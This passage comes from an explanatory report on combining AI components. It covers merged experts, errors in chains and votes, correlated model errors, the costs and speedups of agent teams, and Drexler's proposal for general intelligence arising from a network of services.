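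| Study | Trained separately, then joined | Trained together | What was equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 47.9 | 47.3 | Computation, approximately |
| Shi and colleagues | 47.8 | 46.3 | Computation |
| Shi and colleagues | 47.8 | 51.5 | Data; joint training used twice the computation |
| Morrison and colleagues | 49.1 | 50.5 | New data; the jointly trained model had fewer weights |

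At equal computation, separate training did slightly better, mostly because it processed more data. Training a mixture of experts takes more computation per token, and the machines have to exchange updates constantly. In Meta's comparison, the separate method processed 533 billion tokens and joint training 252 billion for a similar amount of computation. This saving is far smaller than the trillionfold one in the theoretical example, and it comes from running the training more efficiently rather than from the structure of the tasks.

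The results conflict when both methods use the same data. Joint training did clearly better in Shi and colleagues' experiment. In Meta's, joint training scored 46.3 and the separate method scored 47.9, but the jointly trained model had trained first on the specialised data and only later on the full mixture. It scored seven points lower than the separate method on general knowledge, so forgetting is a likely cause.

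Shi and colleagues also tested a system in which a language model reads each question and sends it to a single specialist, which is much closer to the system in Liao and colleagues' theory. The best version averaged 40.8, below both the 47.8 of the model that mixes experts within each layer and the 42.5 of the mathematics specialist alone. On mathematics tests, the mathematics specialist scored 50.4, but routing mistakes lowered the system's score to 41.5 with one router and 21.5 with another.

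Averaging the weights of separately trained models, the most basic form of model merging, is riskier still. It works when the models remain similar. Morrison and colleagues got a score of 36.9 by averaging models that had received only the later stages of training. When heavier training had moved the weights further apart, the averaged model scored 6.5 and hardly worked at all.

Separate training has a clearer advantage when a model needs regular updates. Morrison and colleagues replaced their code expert with a better one and retrained only the router. The score for code rose by 16.5 points, and no other score fell by more than half a point. If a developer adds ten subjects one at a time and each takes one unit of compute to train, retraining on everything so far at each step takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, compared with 10 for training one new expert each time. Joint training can also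 be difficult to balance. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model for which reinforcement learning on three subjects at once required a fragile search for the right mixture. The developers would have had to repeat this search for every new ability. They merged separately trained experts instead.

A combined model that saves on training can need more computation to run. Morrison and colleagues' model scored 48.2 with four of its five experts active on each token but only 36.8 with three, so it could save little computation by leaving experts unused. Its experts also depend on the original model, so replacing that model with a better one means retraining them all.

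## Do errors cancel or pile up when components are combined?

A composite system can do worse than its best component for reasons other than routing mistakes. If the components run in a chain, a failure at any step can spoil the result. Voting can correct one component's mistake, unless the others make the same mistake.

### Chains and votes

If a chain has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and nothing later repairs a mistake, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of 100 steps at 99% each succeeds only 37% of the time. Raising each step to 99.9% lifts this to 90%, but a chain of 1,000 such steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

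Splitting a long task into short ones does not by itself stop errors from piling up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recommends splitting as the best way to make agents more reliable, and estimates that it could raise success on very long tasks towards the rate on short ones. One model in the study, GLM-4.5 Air, completed 94.9% of short tasks and 66.7% of very long ones. But if each of eight short segments succeeds 94.9% of the time, all eight succeed only 66% of the time, so if a very long task amounts to eight short ones, splitting alone gains nothing. Splitting helps if the system can find a failed segment and redo it.

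*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses chains in which a checker accepts or rejects each step and the system retries after a rejection. Retries help the system avoid getting stuck but, as with repeated guesses, do not make accepted steps more reliable. To guarantee that a chain succeeds 95% of the time, fewer than about one in 1,950 accepted steps can be wrong if the chain has 100 steps, and fewer than about one in 19,500 if it has 1,000. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which later steps never repair an error.

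Votes can do much better. If five independent components are each right 90% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is:

$$10\,(0.9)^3(0.1)^2 + 5\,(0.9)^4(0.1) + (0.9)^5 \approx 0.991$$

Suppose instead that all five share half of their errors. In 5% of cases they all make the same mistake, and in the rest each errs independently about 5.3% of the time. The majority is then right only 94.9% of the time, and wrong six times as often as it would be if all errors were independent. Adding more components of the same kind could not raise the majority's accuracy above 95%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for errors that are correlated to any degree.

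### How often models make the same mistake

Different language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors weaken a vote among models whatever their cause.

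*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared error into an equivalent number of independent votes:

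$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% if the errors had been independent. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, but people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

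Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but this may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that rate rose slightly.

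The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than diversity. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept 9.8% of them when the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% when the correlation is 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers the shared error rate to 6.8%.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the models' errors are independent. If one model is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 91.9% of the time, because the weaker pair sometimes outvotes the stronger model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On difficult questions, the vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the group's best member. But when the models were of similar quality, a vote among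 three different models beat a vote among three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

A vote or router can't be right when every member is wrong, and Chen also measured the ceiling this sets. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of questions, so the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, 11.2 points lower. But a router has to predict which model will be right. On a separate mix of questions, a trained router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model.

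The most useful kind of difference between models may be in how they compose their answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated this difference by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. They used responses to open-ended prompts to choose teams of five models, then tested the teams on unrelated questions. Majority votes by these teams gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable teams chosen at random, a much smaller reduction than independent errors would bring.

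### A million moves without an error

Voting has worked best on a task with over a million very simple steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models that had to write out a whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

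Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes both to the call for the next move. For each move, MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other.

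To see how reliable this is, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k)(1−p)^j. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence in which the rival wins, with probability p^j(1−p)^(j+k). The first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of j. The right answer therefore wins the vote with probability:

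$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

All s steps succeed with probability P_step^s. If p is 0.99, the results for 1,048,575 moves are:

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the lead required for a given reliability, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising k from 3 to 4 adds only a third to the cost.

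Making one move per call reduces the number of replies MAKER needs to decide each vote. If each call made 1,000 moves, only about one reply in 23,000 would be completely right, and few replies would match exactly, so each vote would require a vast number of them.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, with k = 3. Its error rate was about one in 1,000 when its replies were short. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run if errors are independent. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

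MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Such replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong far more often than that when the team allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting, and less often when it discarded those replies.

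One move still took 18 votes to settle. In sample replies for the two wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. Both replies gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. This split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won.

The experiment barely tests planning. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle. Each step was also easy to specify, because the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move are enough to choose the next one. An analyst's judgement about whether a company's debts are worrying can't be specified so briefly.

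### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Voting can also make a system worse, according to the formula for P_step. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step and its wrong votes all agree, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. One such step can make the whole run fail, however reliable the other steps are.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces must swap places. They again supplied the strategy, had the model make one move per call and required a lead of three votes. With GPT-5.2, voting solved every run when n was 14 and 96% of runs when n was 16, but none when n was 15. The failures came from a few moves that the model got wrong more than half the time. Length doesn't explain them, because the puzzle takes 288 moves when n is 16 and only 255 when n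 is 15.

Their method, LEAD, uses more context on the difficult moves. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current and previous positions, and LEAD takes a vote among these predictions. An early mistake often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. LEAD solved every run at n = 15 and 80% of runs at n = 17. The difficult moves also differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining several models could help. On the multiple-choice tests, by contrast, models often chose the same wrong option.

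Voting on individual steps does not prevent errors in the component that tracks the steps. In MAKER, that component was an ordinary program. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used a language model instead. The model had to work through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, by calling a second model for the arithmetic. Voting removed almost all the arithmetic errors, but most failed runs came from the coordinating model, which skipped steps, repeated them or made mistakes in the amounts by which MD5 rotates numbers. One skip recurred at the same place.

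### When the system has to find the steps

Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which the agents had to find the steps themselves. To multiply two large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones and others voted on the proposals. The system then split those problems the same way, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of the six-digit ones. But there are well-known ways to split up a multiplication, and the model had probably seen many of them in training.

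Several systems from 2026 plan their own steps on less regular tasks, and revise the plan when it fails:

- *QED* (2026) describes a system for open problems in mathematics. One agent divides a proof into intermediate claims, another writes the proof, and others check it. Depending on what went wrong, the system rewrites the proof, revises the plan or starts again with a new one.
- *MetaDecomp* (2026) describes a planner that draws on a memory of procedures from earlier tasks and reviews its plan when progress stalls.
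- *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a 100% score on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on Android phones, using a planner to divide up each task. The system also verifies its actions and has a procedure for recovering from errors, so the score does not measure the splitting alone.

Planning can remain the hardest part to automate. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes a project in which an AI agent translated a proof from mathematical physics into a form a computer could check. The agent could prove well-specified pieces and split pieces that were too large. People still had to decide where to divide the proof and when to abandon an approach, though the paper predicts that AI systems will improve quickly at this.

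Splitting a task more finely is not always better, either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that an elaborate plan can give a step instructions that don't match what it needs. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) tries to measure such losses. When a search returned a single result, research agents used it in their next turn 57% of the time. He also estimates, from 1,012 labelled runs, that one briefing in 16 sends the receiving agent off target. Together, these figures imply that each extra layer of agents passes on only about 54% of what the layer below found. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the search results that agents ignored may have been useless. In He's model, extra layers also help, because a subordinate agent's confusion mostly disappears when that agent finishes, whereas errors that reach the top agent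 stay in its context.

An error in a plan affects every later step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the faults in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most faults occurred early, as poor decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. Agents detected a problem in about a third of the runs but never removed its effects, even though most runs already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure. The sample included only failures, so it can't show how often teams recover. The findings suggest that a vote on each later step would have come too late in many of these runs, because the agents would have been voting on how to carry out a mistaken plan.

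## When does a team of agents achieve more than a single agent?

Agents can divide up a job as well as vote on its steps. Usually, a lead agent coordinates the work and the other agents, called subagents, report to it. Each subagent starts with an empty context (the text a model can read as it works) and fills it only with material for its own part. The subagents can work at the same time, but the team loses whatever they leave out of their reports. A single agent works more slowly but still has what it read earlier.

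Teams also tend to use more computation, which can improve a single agent's results too. A fair test therefore gives the single agent as much computation as the team.

### Teams on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a test of this kind. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and five arrangements, in 260 configurations altogether, and kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same throughout. One arrangement was a single agent. The other four were teams:

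- independent agents, whose separate outputs the system combined at the end
- agents that worked through a central coordinator
- agents that exchanged messages as equals
- a hybrid, with both a coordinator and messages between agents

The results varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | Arrangement | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Central coordinator | +80.8% |
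| Web browsing | Agents as equals | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a score of 40% to about 72%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide because agents can look into a company's revenue, costs and competitors separately, and a coordinator can combine the answers. In the planning task, each step restricts the later ones, so an agent that takes over halfway needs all the decisions the others have made. Messages pass on only some of these decisions, and they also use up tokens. If four agents split 100,000 tokens equally and each spends 5,000 on reading instructions and exchanging messages, each has 20,000 left for working on the problem. A single agent could use nearly all 100,000.

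Kim and colleagues found that teams also had trouble with tasks that required many tools, such as office work with 16 tools, apparently because each agent's share of the budget was too small. Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent could already get more than about 45% of a task set right. Above that level, there was less room for improvement, and coordination still used part of the team's budget.

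Mistakes spread most when nobody checked them. Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose coordinator checked results before merging them. These figures describe errors in the record of the agents' steps. They can't mean that final answers were wrong 17 times as often, because on any task that a single agent fails more than 6% of the time, the team's failure rate would exceed 100%.

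A 2025 analysis by Cemri and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types. Some come from badly specified tasks or roles, some from agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and some from missing or faulty checks on the result. The classification seems reliable, since its agreement score was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

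The main weakness of Kim and colleagues' study is that their statistical model, which predicts performance from features such as the amount of messaging between agents, explains only about 37% of the variation. The 45% mark is therefore an average tendency that may not hold for a particular task. The model is much better at ranking. On configurations that the researchers had held back, it picked the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

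### Spending more on a team

People who set up a team of agents rarely limit it to the number of tokens a single agent would use. Anthropic's Claude Research, which uses several subagents to look things up, beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens, according to *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI attributes many gains of this kind to the extra tokens, but still counts these gains in favour of teams because a single agent could not have made good use of so many tokens in one context.

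Results for coding are less favourable to teams. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared single agents with teams at equal time and at equal cost. The agents had to build whole programs from a specification, and in some tasks could also run a finished version to see how theirs should behave. On randomly chosen tasks, programs built with subagents passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests and cost up to 3.8 times as much as those built by a single agent.

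The gain was larger on hard tasks. Zhang found evidence of three causes for the gain: teams checked their work more, their agents had fresh contexts, and their code was more modular, with more files and shorter functions. A single agent can also get the first two benefits. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, one extra sentence telling a single agent to start by probing the finished program recovered most of the gain at a fraction of the cost. A single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept the same conversation. Teams had a smaller advantage with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked its own work more.

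Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on 50 web applications, without equalising their budgets. A team could run up to five subagents at once. The score is the share of tests that the finished application passed. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per application | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
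| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Only the first difference in score, 7.3 points, was statistically significant. Sol scored well above 45% alone, so this result does not fit the 45% threshold. However, this team spent two and a half times as much as the single agent.

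A single agent with a larger budget can be an alternative to a team. Sol alone at maximum effort scored higher than its medium-effort team, but cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. Opus alone at medium effort did about as well as Sol's maximum-effort team for less than half the price. Vals AI ran each setup only once, so the smaller differences may be chance, and it tested only one kind of software.

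Most of the extra money went to rereading context. Each subagent has its own context, containing the specification and its work so far, which the system resends to the model at every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million resent tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

### The part that cannot be split

A team could still be worth its price if it finished much sooner. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with several processors, limits how much time it can save. If a fraction s of a job cannot be split, and n workers share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of:

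$$S = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

The denominator is the time the team takes if one worker takes 1. The part that cannot be split still takes s, and the rest takes (1 − s)/n. If a tenth of the work cannot be split, 16 workers are 6.4 times as fast as one, and 1,000 workers are 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than ten times as fast.

The formula leaves out the time spent on coordination. Suppose a lead has to brief each worker and merge its results, and this adds 0.1% of the original time per worker. The total time, as a fraction of the original, is then 0.1 + 0.9/n + 0.001n. It is lowest with 30 workers, who finish about six times as fast as one. A team of 1,000 would take 10% longer than a single worker.

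The savings in the Vals AI test were much smaller. Sol's maximum-effort team cut the time from 38.4 minutes to 27.6. With five workers, Amdahl's law gives this result if about 65% of the job, including coordination, could not be split. Opus's teams were slower than a single agent. Their lead usually wrote an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, so much of the work still happened in sequence.

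Work is hard to split when one part depends on decisions in another. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the example of a task whose input is the output of another task that nobody has designed yet. Anthropic's documentation recommends a single agent or simple subagents over a team whose members talk to each other when the work is sequential, has many dependencies or involves changes to the same file. The German site KIberblick quotes this recommendation in *Agenten-Teams* (2026).

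### Searching for bugs

Searching a large program for bugs is close to an ideal task for a team of agents. An agent can often find a bug in one file without reading most of the others, and missing a bug does not affect the other agents' searches.

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature that lets a lead agent run up to 1,000 subagents in parallel. To demonstrate it, the company hid 70 bugs in a 116,000-line program, according to *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. A single agent found 14 to 27 bugs per run, while a team consistently found 66.

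However, a single run by one agent is a weak baseline. If an agent found 30% of the bugs on each run, and the runs were independent, eight runs would find 94% of them, the same share the team found. Real runs would tend to find the same bugs, so matching the team would probably take more than eight. Comparing the team with repeated single-agent runs would show how much of its gain came from dividing up the code.

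Another Anthropic test does include a comparison with separate agents, along with token costs. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They had identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. The results with the model Claude Mythos Preview were as follows:

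| | Vulnerabilities | Tokens | Tokens per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | About 100,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | About 310,000 |

About half of the vulnerabilities the coordinating agents found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to search. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the cost per vulnerability to be similar for both groups. Much of the coordinating agents' apparent threefold advantage in efficiency therefore came from being free to choose where to search, and a designer could give independent agents the same freedom.

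The two searches had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so the coordinating agents missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary but predicts that coordination will work better in future, because the coordinating agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular types of vulnerability.

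### Building one program together

The parts of a new program depend on one another far more than separate searches for bugs do. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from February 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

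The team had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file. This worked while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect one enormous test. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and compiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down further. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. A better test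 can therefore lower the fraction s in Amdahl's law.

Carlini did not run a single agent on the same budget, so the project can't show how much the team contributed. Better models clearly mattered, since earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler and Opus 4.5's could not handle large projects. Simon Willison's blog reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, compared the team's compiler to "a competent textbook implementation". However, even at its best settings, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisation turned off.

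Translating an existing program is easier to divide because the old version shows how the parts fit together. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the engineer Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from the language Zig to Rust. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, writing a Rust file to match the behaviour of each Zig file, with two reviewers per file. Agents then kept correcting the program until it built and the tests ran clean. Eleven days after the first change, Bun had roughly 750,000 lines of Rust and passed 99.8% of its existing tests.

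Teams do much worse when nobody has divided up the work and no test can check the result. In another experiment in *Patterns and problems*, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, and none ran at a speed that suited human players. In teams of 80, agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared program but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, had little effect.

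### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematical proof suits large teams of agents better than game design does, because the proof assistant Lean can check each piece. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a researcher and dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

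Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of the proof, solved this. An agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and the graph links each statement to its pieces, so any agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on. Each statement has its own file, which Lean can check separately. This let many agents work at once without editing the same files.

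In a second experiment, 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database that worked much like Hearsay-II's blackboard. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because earlier teams of 100 had often run out of memory, disk space or processing power when sharing one.

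The second team had a considerable head start. Martin lists what it received:

- 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it
- the definitions that those statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the standard route to the proof
- 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved

The milestones set out the main stages of the proof, but the agents still had to find the steps between them, and the lead had to divide up the work.

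The time fell about ninefold, from 264 hours to 28.7, though the second team probably had at least ten times as many agents. The new proof needed a third as many output tokens, and the second team wrote about three times as many per hour. The saving in tokens could easily come from the head start or the newer model, so the larger team may have made the work only about three times as fast. This estimate is rough because the tools and the model both changed between the runs. Without a run by a single agent, we also can't tell how far either team was from the limit in Amdahl's law.

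### Copies of one model

Nearly all of these teams consist of copies of one general model that have different instructions and have read different things. Carlini gave some of his agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation. These roles changed what the agents worked on, but gave them no ability that Opus 4.6 lacked. For instance, the team never produced compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its code came to more than 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage.

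Copies also tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, each member of a team had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a compiler or a program that renders images by simulating light. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. A team of copies therefore explores fewer possibilities than one would expect from its size, for much the same reason that similar models share errors when they vote.

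Dividing information among a team of agents can make it less accurate than a single agent. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which should have led the group to the right option once combined. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

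Many companies have built teams with a different subagent for each subject, such as invoices, deliveries or returns. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises them to consider merging these subagents into one agent that loads the instructions and tools for a subject when it needs them. In comparisons at several companies, this design often gave better results than a set of subagents or one long prompt covering everything, and it often cost less. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), every handover between agents is a summary that loses some detail. One customer found the single agent about twice as fast. The evidence comes from Anthropic's work with unnamed customers.

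Anthropic still recommends subagents when an agent's context gets long enough to hurt its performance, when several tasks can run at once, or when an agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools. It published this advice within weeks of launching the 1,000-agent feature. The two are compatible because the advice is mainly about dividing work by subject, while the feature divides large amounts of similar work.

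These results support the assembly view less than the size of the teams might suggest. The teams gained most where many agents did the same kind of work in parallel, and one general model could often replace a set of subject specialists. But those specialists were general models with special instructions, so replacing them with one model is no reason to drop components that work differently, such as Lean, which both Fermat teams relied on.

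### Training agents to cooperate

Developers have mostly made agents cooperate by writing instructions for them. The prompt for Claude Research, for example, specified the subagents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would instead train models to decide how many agents to use and how to split a task, just as earlier training had removed the need to tell models to think step by step.

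In the simplest version of such training, a team attempts many tasks, a checker scores the results, and training makes the decisions from successful runs more likely. The trouble is working out which agent deserves the credit. If every agent receives the team's score, training also rewards an agent that did nothing useful in a successful run. One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it made:

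$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

G is the team's score, and G₋ᵢ is what the score would have been without agent i. Suppose three agents check a set of accounts, and the team scores a point for each different error it finds. The first agent finds errors A and B, the second finds B and C, and the third finds only B. The team scores 3. Without the first agent it would have scored 2, so that agent's reward is 1. The second agent's reward is also 1, for the same reason. The third agent's reward is 0 because the other two also found B.

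This discourages duplicated work, but no agent gets credit for B, since the others would have found it anyway. If all three learned to ignore errors like B, the team would miss them. Finding out how the team would have done without an agent can also require rerunning the task, which would take a lot of compute for a team of 1,000. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by training a small coordinator and leaving the other models unchanged.

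Newer models seem to cooperate better in some ways. For example, Sonnet 5 used shared files successfully, although we can't tell from the game experiment whether training for teamwork was the reason. The second Fermat team partly fits Epoch AI's prediction. It managed without a platform designed for proofs, but people still set up the hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers.

Epoch AI's prediction was mainly about agents that work for the same user or come from the same company. Epoch AI was much less certain about how agents from different companies, with competing interests, would work together.

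## Could general intelligence arise from a network of services?

Agents on one team share a goal and usually work for one user. In two proposals, general intelligence could arise from a much larger and looser arrangement, in which many AI systems do jobs for one another. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a set of services that can add new services to itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a network of agents that delegate to one another.

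### Services that develop other services

In Drexler's model, a service is a bounded task that a system performs with bounded resources for a client, which can be a person or another program. A translation service, for example, takes in a text and returns a translation, which completes the job. Drexler argues that optimising such a system for quality and efficiency keeps it on its task, because any computation it uses for something else is wasted.

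Drexler's services perform bounded tasks, but they can have broad knowledge. A good translation system, for example, could use deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, since people write about all of them.

Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and points out that developing a capability is itself a task that AI systems can perform for a client. A set of services that includes one for developing capabilities can keep extending what it can do, so the set as a whole would be general even though each service does a bounded task.

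The answer depends on distinguishing learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and in humans the two are hard to separate. In software, one program can perform a task while another does the learning. For example, a translation program's weights can stay fixed while it works, and a development service can gather data from many copies of it, then train, test and release a better version. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so by his definition most of the intelligence would belong to the development service.

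### A task nobody planned for

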